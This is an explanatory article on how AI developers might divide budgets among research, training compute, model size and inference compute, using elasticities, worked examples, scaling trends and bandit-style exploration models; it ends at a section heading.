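# Marginal returns on research, compute and model size in AI progress

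## What goes into AI progress, and what a marginal return is

An AI developer can improve its systems by spending more on research (people and the experiments they run), on computing power ("compute") for training, or on a larger model. The marginal return on each of these is the extra progress from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. A developer that knew its marginal returns would know where to spend its next dollar, but they are hard to measure because a company rarely changes one input at a time.

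OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had made each earlier generation of its GPT models roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was also very large, but many people found it disappointing. The data analyst Josh You believes that OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from its rival Anthropic, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer. GPT-5, released that summer, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 and still beat it on a range of benchmarks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

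GPT-5 probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 if the compute for experiments is counted along with the final training run, as the research organisation Epoch AI does. GPT-5's smaller final run therefore does not establish that research matters more than size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* puts OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It attributes the smaller final run partly to market pressure, since a larger one would have taken longer, and expects the next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5 did.

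### The inputs

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The adjustable numbers in a model are called its parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. During training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, called the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating point operations). The first stage of training uses the most compute and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues.

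Larger models take more compute to train. A standard "dense" model uses every parameter on every piece of text, so doubling the parameters roughly doubles the operations needed for the same data. Developers usually give a larger model more data as well, and if both double, the compute quadruples. Compute depends less closely on total size in sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any piece of text. If a dense model grew 24 times larger and its data grew in proportion, it would need 576 times the compute. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects models 24 times larger for only 15 times the compute, because of a sparser design and a shortage of data. In both kinds of model, adding parameters is one way to use training compute, and the main alternative is a longer run on more data.

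A larger dense model also needs more inference compute (the computing power used to run a trained model) for every answer. More inference compute can also make a model more capable. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems when they have more computing power for those steps.

*When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides research staff at most frontier companies into two overlapping roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Both depend on experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train a model for release. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing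 the AI Chip Users explorer* that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. AI systems now do a growing part of the work. Research effort (R) is a single index that combines the people, the experimental compute and the AI systems.

Much of what research produces is better algorithms, and the gains from them vary enormously. Most are small efficiency improvements that fit into an existing design and reduce the compute it needs, such as a different way of rescaling the numbers between layers or a better schedule for how fast the parameters change. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed several of these improvements one at a time from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most had reduced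 the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

An architecture change replaces the design itself. The best-known example, the Transformer of 2017, uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of a text, and it underlies most leading models today. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that its inventors worked with roughly the data and compute that had been available before, so the advance came from human expertise. Such changes make returns on research hard to estimate. Small gains are frequent enough to average, but one new architecture can dominate a decade of progress, and nobody knows how much research effort the next one will take.

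### Average, marginal and diminishing returns

The average return on an input is all the progress it has bought divided by all the money spent on it. It can point in the opposite direction from the marginal return. Suppose a developer scores progress in points, and that the points from different kinds of spending simply add up:

| Spending on | Spent so far | Points so far | Average return (points per $1m) | Points from the next $10m | Marginal return (points per $1m) |
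|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model | $100m | 60 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Longer training | $40m | 20 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Research | $25m | 10 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 |

The larger model has the best record, but spending the next $10 million on it would bring the smallest gain. If the developer moved $10 million from model size to research, it would gain 3 points and lose a little over 1.

The contributions of real inputs do not simply add up. A research idea yields nothing without a training run to use it in, so there is often no correct way to divide past progress among the inputs. Marginal returns avoid this problem because they depend only on what changes when one input grows a little.

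Elasticity is the same idea in percentages: the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. It connects the other two measures, since

marginal return = elasticity × average return.

In the table, the elasticity is about 0.17 (0.1 divided by 0.6) for the larger model and 0.75 for research. Economists like elasticities because they do not depend on units, which helps when one input is measured in researchers and another in arithmetic operations.

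Returns diminish when each further unit adds less than the last. An older CSET report gives a clear example, using models long since overtaken. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. The projected share was 80% at $1 billion and 90% at $1 trillion. That works out to $9 million per percentage point for the first step, $180 million for the second and about $100 billion for the third. By the time of the report, however, record pass rates had already exceeded those figures because users had found cleverer ways to apply existing models.

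Researchers disagree about how much diminishing returns matter. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they are strong enough for models with small budgets to catch up eventually, and that even a company that scales exponentially faster than everyone else would keep little advantage. Their model assumes a fixed objective, which is to predict the next word in the same kind of text. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) starts from much the same curve and attributes continued progress to developers repeatedly doubling the efficiency with which they turn resources into useful compute. The two accounts are compatible, and which one describes the future better depends largely on whether the doublings continue and what resources they require.

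### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Comparing research with compute requires a common unit. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) supplied it by borrowing from classical computer science, where a better algorithm solves the same problem in fewer steps. The paper held performance constant and measured how much training compute it took to get there. Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of that amount, so if the compute needed for a given capability halves, A doubles. Effective compute is A × T, where T is the training compute actually used.

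They estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold while algorithms became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They called this the more speculative part of their work, since the 25-fold figure came from a single image-recognition task. They count the extra parameters and data in a bigger run as part of T, so model size is not a separate input alongside research and compute. The developer has to decide how to divide money between raising A and raising T, and how to divide T between parameters and data.

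If effective compute is all that matters, capability can be written as Y = F(A × T). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses this form and assumes only that the function F is smooth. A one per cent rise in A changes the product as much as a one per cent rise in T, so capability has the same elasticity with respect to both. For example, an algorithm that halves the compute needed is worth as much to that training run as doubling the hardware. Whatever the shape of F, the comparison therefore depends on whether it costs less to make algorithms one per cent better or training runs one per cent bigger.

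This holds only if the percentage saving is the same at every scale. Suppose a new algorithm achieves for $50 million what the old one achieved for $100 million. Spending $100 million on the new algorithm will match spending $200 million on the old one only if the saving is still one half at that higher level. The saving there may be smaller or larger.

The Transformer looks like a case of the second kind, a scale-dependent improvement, which saves a larger fraction of compute in large runs than in small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the network type that dominated language modelling before it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match the Transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a more demanding level. No single value of A can describe such an improvement, and it is worth more to a developer with a large budget. The experiments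 used networks of at most 29 million parameters, so the size of the advantage at the frontier is an extrapolation. Most of the small tweaks seemed to save about the same fraction of compute at every scale the team tried.

### Where the comparison came from

Researchers had been choosing between better ideas and more computing power for decades before anyone measured the tradeoff. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, is the best-known account of it. The essay reviews 70 years of AI and concludes that general methods that exploit computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go some twenty years later, and it had happened in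 speech recognition before either. Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as if their computing power were constant, and then the price of computation falls so far that the plan is obsolete.

Sutton's essay is closer to an argument about which research to do than to a case for buying compute instead of doing research, which is how people often cite it. The two methods he recommends, search and learning, are algorithms that somebody had to invent. His conclusion is also about 70 years of AI research, so it doesn't settle where the next dollar should go.

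In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws for language models, which are fitted equations that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. Developers could now estimate what a bigger run would achieve before paying for it. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) stresses that the same equations describe diminishing returns, because each added unit of parameters, data or compute reduces the error by less than the one before. The equations are only regularities in past data. Bengio and colleagues note that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size but may fail beyond the range anyone has tried.

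### How fast training compute and its cost are growing

Developers have responded by scaling up quickly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×), doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold in total.

To estimate the cost of a training run in dollars, Epoch AI divides the number of operations by what one chip delivers in an hour (its peak speed times the share of that peak it achieves), then multiplies the resulting chip-hours by an hourly price. If the chips have a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, achieve 40% of it and cost $2 an hour, a run of 5×10^26 operations, Epoch's figure for xAI's Grok 4, needs about 350 million chip-hours and costs about $700 million. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a frontier run in early 2026 at roughly $500 million, and that of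 a next-generation run at $1 billion to $10 billion.

Costs have grown 3.5× a year, more slowly than compute, because hardware keeps improving. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2× a year, close to the growth in compute, though the figures cover slightly different periods.

Capability has risen in a much straighter line. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Training compute has grown exponentially, at 5× a year, so each point has come with about 12% more of it. That 12% doesn't measure how much extra training compute a point requires, because algorithms were also improving and inference compute was growing over the same period.

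The companies' total compute budgets, which cover serving customers as well as research and training, have risen just as steeply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

This pace may not last. The leading laboratories have outgrown the rest of the market partly because they still use a limited share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projects that this share will be much larger within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how many chips the world produces. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5× a year. For that growth to speed up, the whole industry would have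 to build faster, and it is already investing close to $1 trillion a year.

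## Dividing a fixed budget between research and compute

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget this year and wants the most capable model it can buy. It spends x dollars on research, including experimental compute, and the remaining c dollars on training compute. This one-period problem leaves out the effect of this year's research on later models.

At the best split, the last dollar buys the same amount of progress in each use. If the last dollar on research bought more than the last dollar on compute, the developer could move a dollar across and get a better model for the same money, so the split could not have been the best one. In calculus, with Y for capability, the condition is

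dY/dx = dY/dc.

The rule works for any number of uses, as long as returns diminish. Otherwise, the point where marginal returns are equal could be the worst split. Even with diminishing returns, the right amount to spend on something is zero if the first dollar spent on it buys less than the last dollar spent elsewhere.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has $3 billion to divide between research and training compute, and its effective compute equals x^0.5 × c, where x is research spending and c is compute spending, both in billions of dollars. The exponents are invented for this example. Training compute is proportional to the money spent on it because chips have a going price. Algorithmic efficiency rises with the square root of research spending, so the developer has to quadruple research spending to double efficiency.

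The exponents are also the elasticities, so one per cent more research spending raises effective compute by 0.5%, and one per cent more compute spending raises it by 1%. An extra dollar is a bigger percentage of a small amount than of a large one, so the proportional gain per extra dollar is 0.5/x for research spending x and 1/c for compute spending c. The two gains are equal when c = 2x, which splits a $3 billion budget into $1 billion for research and $2 billion for compute.

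| Research | Training compute | Effective compute | Cost of 1% better algorithms | Cost of 1% more training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5bn | $2.5bn | 1.77 | $10m | $25m |
| $1bn | $2bn | 2.00 | $20m | $20m |
| $1.5bn | $1.5bn | 1.84 | $30m | $15m |
| $2bn | $1bn | 1.41 | $40m | $10m |

At an even split, the last $10 million spent on compute adds about 0.67% to effective compute, while the last $10 million spent on research adds about 0.33%. The developer should therefore keep moving money from research to compute until the costs in the last two columns match.

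A developer loses little by getting the split somewhat wrong. The even split gives up 8% of the effective compute available. Training compute at the frontier grows 5× a year, so a developer makes that up in about three weeks.

### Spending shares as elasticities

Outsiders rarely know the elasticities, but they can sometimes see how a company spends its money. If the company divides its budget optimally, they can use the rule in reverse to infer the relative elasticities from its spending. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive this for a developer minimizing the cost of a given amount of research effort.

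Cost minimisation requires each input's price to be proportional to its marginal product, the economists' name for its marginal return. Otherwise the developer could save money by buying a little more of one input and a little less of another. Multiplying both sides by the quantity bought turns price into spending. Spending on an input is then proportional to its marginal product times its quantity, and dividing that product by total research effort gives the elasticity. So

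share of spending = the input's elasticity ÷ the sum of all the elasticities.

If doubling every input doubles the output (constant returns to scale), the elasticities add up to one and each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. In the worked example they add up to 1.5, so research has an elasticity of 0.5 but a share of one third. Cunningham and colleagues assume constant returns for research effort and argue that this does not make their model less general. Research effort is an index without natural units, so they can include any departure from constant returns in the next step of the model, where effort produces better algorithms.

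A developer may be wrong about its own returns, in which case its spending reflects its beliefs about marginal products. Cunningham and colleagues regard those beliefs as still informative about the true marginal products, but the worked example suggests some caution. A developer that wrongly thought research had an elasticity of 1 would split its $3 billion evenly, and anyone reading its accounts would conclude that research and compute mattered equally. Because the mistake reduces effective compute by only 8%, competition might take a long time to expose it.

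The inferred elasticity for compute also depends on how spending is categorized. Epoch AI estimates that about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of released models. Counting the other $4.5 billion as "compute" implies a far larger elasticity for compute than counting it as "research", as the worked example does.

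### How easily one input replaces another

An elasticity taken from today's accounts describes small changes around today's mix of inputs. Whether it survives a large change depends on how easily the inputs replace each other, and economists usually choose between two formulas for this. Take research effort R produced from experimental compute E and researchers' labour L, with a weight g between zero and one. The Cobb-Douglas form is

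R = E^g × L^(1−g),

and its elasticities are g and 1 − g however far the inputs grow. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies this form to AI research, treating computing resources as capital and the number of people in AI-related occupations as labour.

The constant-elasticity-of-substitution form has one more parameter, the elasticity of substitution, sigma:

R = [g × E^s + (1−g) × L^s]^(1/s), where s = (sigma − 1)/sigma.

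The inputs are complements when sigma is below one, so the scarcer input limits how much the other can add. They are substitutes when sigma is above one, and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas when sigma is exactly one. In the table below, both inputs start at one unit with equal weights, and compute then rises while the number of researchers stays the same.

| Sigma | R after 10× compute | R after 100× compute | Elasticity of compute after the 10× rise (0.5 at the start) |
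|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 0.09 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.3 | 30 | 0.76 |

All three developers start with identical budgets, half of which goes to compute. If the inputs to research are complements, research effort cannot exceed 2, no matter how much compute the developer adds. If they are substitutes, compute matters more as it becomes plentiful.

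The estimated gain in research effort can depend heavily on the assumed elasticity of substitution, sigma. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a Cobb-Douglas form, which means a sigma of 1. For the elasticity of research effort with respect to cognitive labour, it uses labour's share of research and development spending across the economy, about 70%. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour, supplied by AI, would then raise research effort 25-fold. With the same 70% share and a sigma of 0.5, research effort would rise only 3.3-fold.

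Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe two plausible possibilities. Better researchers might design their experiments more carefully and run small ones in place of large ones, which would make labour a substitute for compute. Or ideas might eventually need compute-intensive tests, however capable the researchers are. Developers' responses to price changes offer a way to distinguish the two. If the price of compute halves while wages stay the same, a cost-minimising developer with an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of its spending will rise. With a sigma of 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, and the share will fall. Under Cobb-Douglas, where sigma is 1, the share stays the same. Whitfill and Wu applied this approach to data from four AI companies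 and got conflicting estimates of sigma.

Their method also shows why a one-period rule is useful to companies that plan over many years. They split the developer's problem in two. The developer first decides how much research effort, training compute and inference compute to have each year, which requires planning ahead. It then finds the cheapest mix of people and experimental compute that delivers the chosen effort, which it can do without considering future years. Later work has kept to this narrower problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks are complements and that the developer divides labour and compute to maximise research output, but it leaves the division of compute among all its roles to future research.

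### Following the steepest slope

No developer knows the whole formula relating its budget split to capability, but it can estimate which use of money currently adds the most capability per dollar, move some of the budget there, and estimate again. Mathematicians call this gradient ascent. It lets a developer improve the split without knowing which split is best.

In the worked example, the developer starts from the even split and moves $100 million at a time from research to compute. Effective compute rises from 1.84 to 1.89, 1.94, 1.97, 1.99 and 2.00. The next move would lower it, so the developer stops at the best split without knowing the exponents. This works because effective compute has a single peak and rises with every step towards it.

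A developer that always funds the largest immediate gain can miss a better architecture. Suppose its best model scores 100, and each further $100 million spent on refining that design adds 2 points. A new architecture would score 60 after the first $100 million, 90 after the second and 120 after the third. The developer releases whichever model is better, so the first $200 million spent on the new architecture adds nothing and the next $100 million adds 20 points. Spending the same $300 million on the old design would add 6. A developer looking only at the next $100 million would therefore never start on the new architecture. It would stay at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

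Capability thresholds cause a similar problem. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish a model's performance, such as its error in predicting the next word, from its capabilities, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves continuously with investment, but a capability may appear abruptly. If customers pay only for the capability, the measured return on the last dollar can stay close to zero until the capability appears, then become very large. A developer can track performance to see whether its investment is improving the model, but it still has to guess what level of performance will produce the valuable capability.

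Other gains appear only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms then help only if there is enough compute to use them. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Doubling A alone leaves it at 100, doubling T alone raises it to 200, and doubling both raises it to 400. A developer that tested the better algorithm at its current scale would conclude that it was worthless, and would discover its value only by testing it again with more compute. The Transformer is a milder example. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a small trial would have underestimated it.

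The slopes also depend on which methods developers have already looked for. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found so many algorithms that work best at large scale because growing compute made such algorithms worth finding. If compute stayed scarce, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Measured returns to research at a fixed scale may therefore be low partly because researchers have had little reason to look for such methods.

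### Training against inference compute

The equal-return rule also applies to the choice between training compute and inference compute. A developer can often reach the same performance by training a model more or by letting it do more work on each answer. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* begins with an apparent coincidence, that training a model took about as much compute as a year of OpenAI's inference. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens (fragments of words) a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and processing a token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference.

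Epoch AI's explanation is that increasing either kind of compute by some factor lets a developer cut the other by roughly the same factor. Suppose ten times as much training compute lets a developer cut inference compute to a tenth with no loss of quality. A developer using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then reduce its total from 101 to 20 by switching to 10 and 10. No further switch would reduce the total, because when the two amounts are equal, a small percentage increase in one adds as much compute as the same percentage cut in the other saves.

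The general formula follows from the result about shares. Suppose m orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of extra training compute save n orders of magnitude of inference compute. For performance to stay the same, m times the elasticity of training must equal n times the elasticity of inference. The elasticities are then in the ratio n to m, and so are the best amounts to spend:

training's share = n/(m + n), inference's share = m/(m + n).

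If, for example, an order of magnitude more training compute saves two orders of magnitude of inference compute, training should get two thirds of the total. A developer should spend ten times as much on one as on the other only if the exchange rate is ten to one. This rate only has to hold near the developer's current levels of training and inference compute.

The exchange rate itself came from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, who studied the language and game-playing systems of the time. They counted a technique as an efficient exchange only while the marginal rate was better than six to one. The largest exchanges they found were roughly these:

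| Technique | Range of training compute | Range of inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 16× | 5× |
| Removing unimportant parameters after training ("pruning") | 10× | 10× |
| Searching through possible moves in a board game | 40× | 40× |
| Making many attempts, with costly checking | 10× | 28× |
| Making many attempts, with cheap checking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

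Their rule of thumb was that a technique could cut either training or inference compute about tenfold in return for raising the other by somewhat more than tenfold. That estimate predates reasoning models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) includes them and reaches a similar figure. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, leading models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10^25 reached with 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla puts the extra inference needed to cut training compute tenfold at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but those token counts differ by only about 14-fold. The discrepancy has little effect on the split, since Epoch AI's formula gives training 58% of the compute with the 25-fold figure and 54% with the 14-fold one.

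Even a much more lopsided estimate gives inference and training comparable shares of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord concluded that 100 times more inference helps as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. In the formula, that gives inference two thirds of the compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt the estimate: Ord read it off a few points on an OpenAI chart whose compute axis had no numbers, and better training algorithms can make the returns to reinforcement learning much steeper.

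How companies divide their compute is broadly consistent with the argument, though the ratio of training to inference again depends on what counts as training. The analyst Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, estimates that a leading laboratory uses about 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the models it releases and 40% for inference. The ratio is 60 to 40 if research counts as training and 10 to 40 if only development does, so the two are within a factor of ten either way.

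Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a similar conclusion from diminishing returns in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his stylised example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half of it on training. Raising training's share to 70% would increase training compute only 1.4 times. If capability grows with the logarithm of compute, that gives about 15% of the gain from a tenfold increase, and the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring better engineers. He said of the right share for training, "Not 5%, not 95%." He added that companies don't fully control the split. They buy compute before they know how much customers will want, and if demand is higher than expected, serving it leaves less compute for research.

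The amount of inference a developer expects to run also affects which model it should train. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed a training budget and an inference budget in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, then looked for the best combination of model size, training data and number of attempts per question. With a fixed inference budget, a model one fifth the size can make five attempts for each one the larger model makes. If the small model is right 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of at least one correct answer, which beats a larger model that is right 50% of the time on its only attempt. If the small model is right 10% of the time, its chance is 41% and the larger model does better.

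Roberts and colleagues fitted their equations to 106 models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model, trained on far more data, than the usual rule for training alone recommends. Their models all had fewer than a billion parameters, so applying the result to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. Their measure also counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, which is useful only when someone can identify the correct attempt.

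Training can also make each further attempt more productive. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) analyzes this effect in a simplified mathematical model that divides one budget between training examples and attempts at answering. Once training no longer changes how quickly extra attempts help, the developer should follow the usual rule and fund training until its marginal gain matches that of more attempts. Before then, training is worth more than this rule implies, because it raises the return on all later attempts.

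There are limits to how far training compute can replace inference compute, and vice versa. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, although newer models generally keep improving for longer. Lines connecting combinations of training and inference compute that give equal scores are roughly L-shaped. Near the corner, each can replace the other, but along the arms, adding more of one barely reduces how much of the other is needed. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the trade-off disappeared in the board game Hex as programs approached perfect play. Epoch AI notes that inference could still come to dominate spending if developers use up every known way of saving inference compute. Some tasks remain out of reach for a given model however much inference compute it gets, so they require more training.

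## Investing over time, with discounting and exploration

Research done this year can improve every later model, and chips bought this year still work next year, so a developer that plans ahead has to count these later gains when it divides its budget. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how to choose a series of actions, has a standard way to describe such problems. It can illustrate how a developer might divide its budget, but it isn't an established model of the industry.

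The state is the set of algorithms the developer knows at the start of a year, with efficiency A, and the computing power it owns. The action is how it divides the year's spending between research and compute. The reward is what it gains that year, which could be capability or revenue. The discount factor, delta, is the weight on a gain one year away relative to the same gain today, so at a delta of 0.95, 100 units next year are worth 95 now.

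The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, connects them:

V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + delta × V(s′)].

V(s) is the value of state s, the discounted total of all rewards from then on if the developer always makes the best choice. r(s, a) is this year's reward, and s′ is next year's state. If the developer is unsure of next year's state, it uses the average of V over the possibilities. The equation reduces planning over many years to choosing this year's action, because V(s′) already includes all later rewards.

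The equal-return rule still applies, with one more term. The last dollar in each use should bring the same total of immediate reward plus delta times the increase in V(s′). Research may therefore be the best use of a dollar even if it does nothing for this year's model. Developers don't know V, so they have to estimate what better algorithms will be worth to them in several years.

Economists have built models with similar ingredients. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Capability and safety knowledge build up over time, and more capable AI models do research faster. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose and how late each capability arrives.

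In Gan's model, the best split of compute today depends on what happens after capability research ends, which a one-period rule leaves out. Slowing that research delays both better models for customers and the extra compute they will receive once it is finished. If finishing would raise customer services by less than 34%, extra safety compute should come from capability research first. Above that threshold, it should come from customers. The 34% comes from an invented scenario, but the later period matters in general.

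### Gains now and gains later

Suppose a developer can spend the same money on scaling or on research. Scaling adds 10 units of progress now, and 70% of the gain survives each year as chips wear out and rivals catch up. Research adds nothing now and 4 units in every later year. The discounted totals are

scaling = 10/(1 − 0.7 × delta), research = 4 × delta/(1 − delta).

| Delta | Scaling | Research | Research with a 10% yearly chance of copying |
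|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 22.7 | 16.0 | 10.3 |
| 0.86 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 13.7 |
| 0.95 | 29.9 | 76.0 | 23.6 |

The two options tie at a delta of about 0.863, which corresponds to a discount rate of 16% a year. A company whose investors require 20% a year would choose scaling, and a government that discounts at 5% would choose research. Even without discounting, the running total for research passes that of scaling only in the ninth year.

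The last column assumes a 10% chance each year that rivals copy the research, after which it gives the developer no further advantage. At a delta of 0.95, this risk reverses the result, though a yearly risk of a little over 7% would be enough to do so. A new method that makes the old one obsolete would have the same effect on the developer's return.

Copying is a realistic concern. Epoch AI says that algorithms spread from leading laboratories when researchers gossip or change jobs, and when outsiders reconstruct methods from public information. Once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, others may also try harder to reproduce it. But copying only moves some of the benefit of research to other developers, so someone who cared about AI progress as a whole would leave out the 10% risk and choose research at a delta of 0.95.

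The example also favours scaling by assuming that its gains arrive at once. Developers have to order chips and build data centres first, and Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. If the gains from scaling arrived two years late, its total at a delta of 0.80 would fall from 22.7 to 14.5, and research would have the higher total at that delta too. A high discount rate favours whichever investment produces gains soonest, and that is not necessarily compute.

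### Paying to find out

So far we have assumed that the developer knows what each option will bring. It doesn't know this for an untried architecture, and trying one has value as information even if it will most likely fail.

The standard model for this is the bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. Exploitation means playing the machine with the best record, and exploration means playing another one to learn about it.

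A developer might have to choose between two architectures. Its existing one brings 5 units of progress a year for certain. A new one has a 10% chance of bringing 10 units a year and otherwise brings none, and a one-year trial would reveal which. The new architecture would bring an average of only 1 unit a year, so a developer that looked only one year ahead would never try it.

The developer loses an average of 4 units in the first year of the trial. If the trial fails, the developer goes back to the old architecture and loses nothing more. If it succeeds, the developer gains 5 more units in every later year. At a delta of 0.95, the later years are worth 19 times a yearly gain, so the expected benefit is 10% × 5 × 19 = 9.5 units and the trial is worthwhile. At a delta of 0.80, they are worth only 4 times a yearly gain, so the expected benefit is 2 units and the developer should keep the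 old architecture. The break-even delta is about 0.89.

The Bellman equation can account for this if the state includes the developer's beliefs. A failed trial leaves the developer's algorithms and chips unchanged but updates its beliefs, which is the purpose of the trial. The value of that information depends on how reliable the trial is. Small trials can miss good architectures because some show their advantage only at large scale, as the Transformer partly did. If a small trial missed half of the good architectures, the expected benefit at a delta of 0.95 would halve to 4.75 units, and the trial would barely be worth its cost.

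Exact solutions become impractical when there are many options, so people use simpler rules. A greedy rule always picks the option with the highest estimated payoff. It has the same weakness as following the steepest slope, because it may never try the option that would have turned out best. Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) rules add a bonus for options with little evidence behind them. The common version, UCB1, picks the option with the highest value of

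average reward so far + √(2 ln N / J),

where N is the number of trials across all options and J is the number for that option. Suppose one option has averaged 0.6 over 80 trials and another has averaged 0.4 over 20. Their scores are 0.94 and 1.08, so the rule picks the second. As its trials accumulate, its bonus shrinks, and it has to earn its place on results.

Real laboratories seem to do something similar, at least in biology. In *Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff*, Zhuo fitted bandit models to laboratories in the Protein Structure Initiative, a $1.3 billion American programme that ran from 2000 to 2015 and aimed to determine the structures of proteins. The laboratories ran nearly a million trials on more than 300,000 proteins, and 98% of the trials failed. The data recorded each day's choices, so Zhuo could estimate what the laboratories valued, how they learned from results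 and which rule best described their decisions.

A version of UCB1 whose exploration bonus shrinks with time best fitted the decisions of every laboratory. When fitted to the early data and tested on later decisions, it gave a probability of 73–87% to trials that the laboratories ran and less than 1% to those they didn't. Zhuo then simulated other rules, and greedy ones did worse in every laboratory. One large laboratory could have gained up to 28% by exploring for a set period and then committing to the best projects, while some others were already using the best of the practical rules tested. Perfect knowledge of each project's prospects would have nearly doubled the rewards.

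These results support paying for exploration, but an AI developer faces a harder problem. The biologists could choose from a long list of known proteins and run many trials on similar ones. An AI developer can afford only a few large training runs, and somebody has to invent a new architecture before anyone can test it. Zhuo's model does not cover how projects are added to the list.

### GATE, a model of the whole economy

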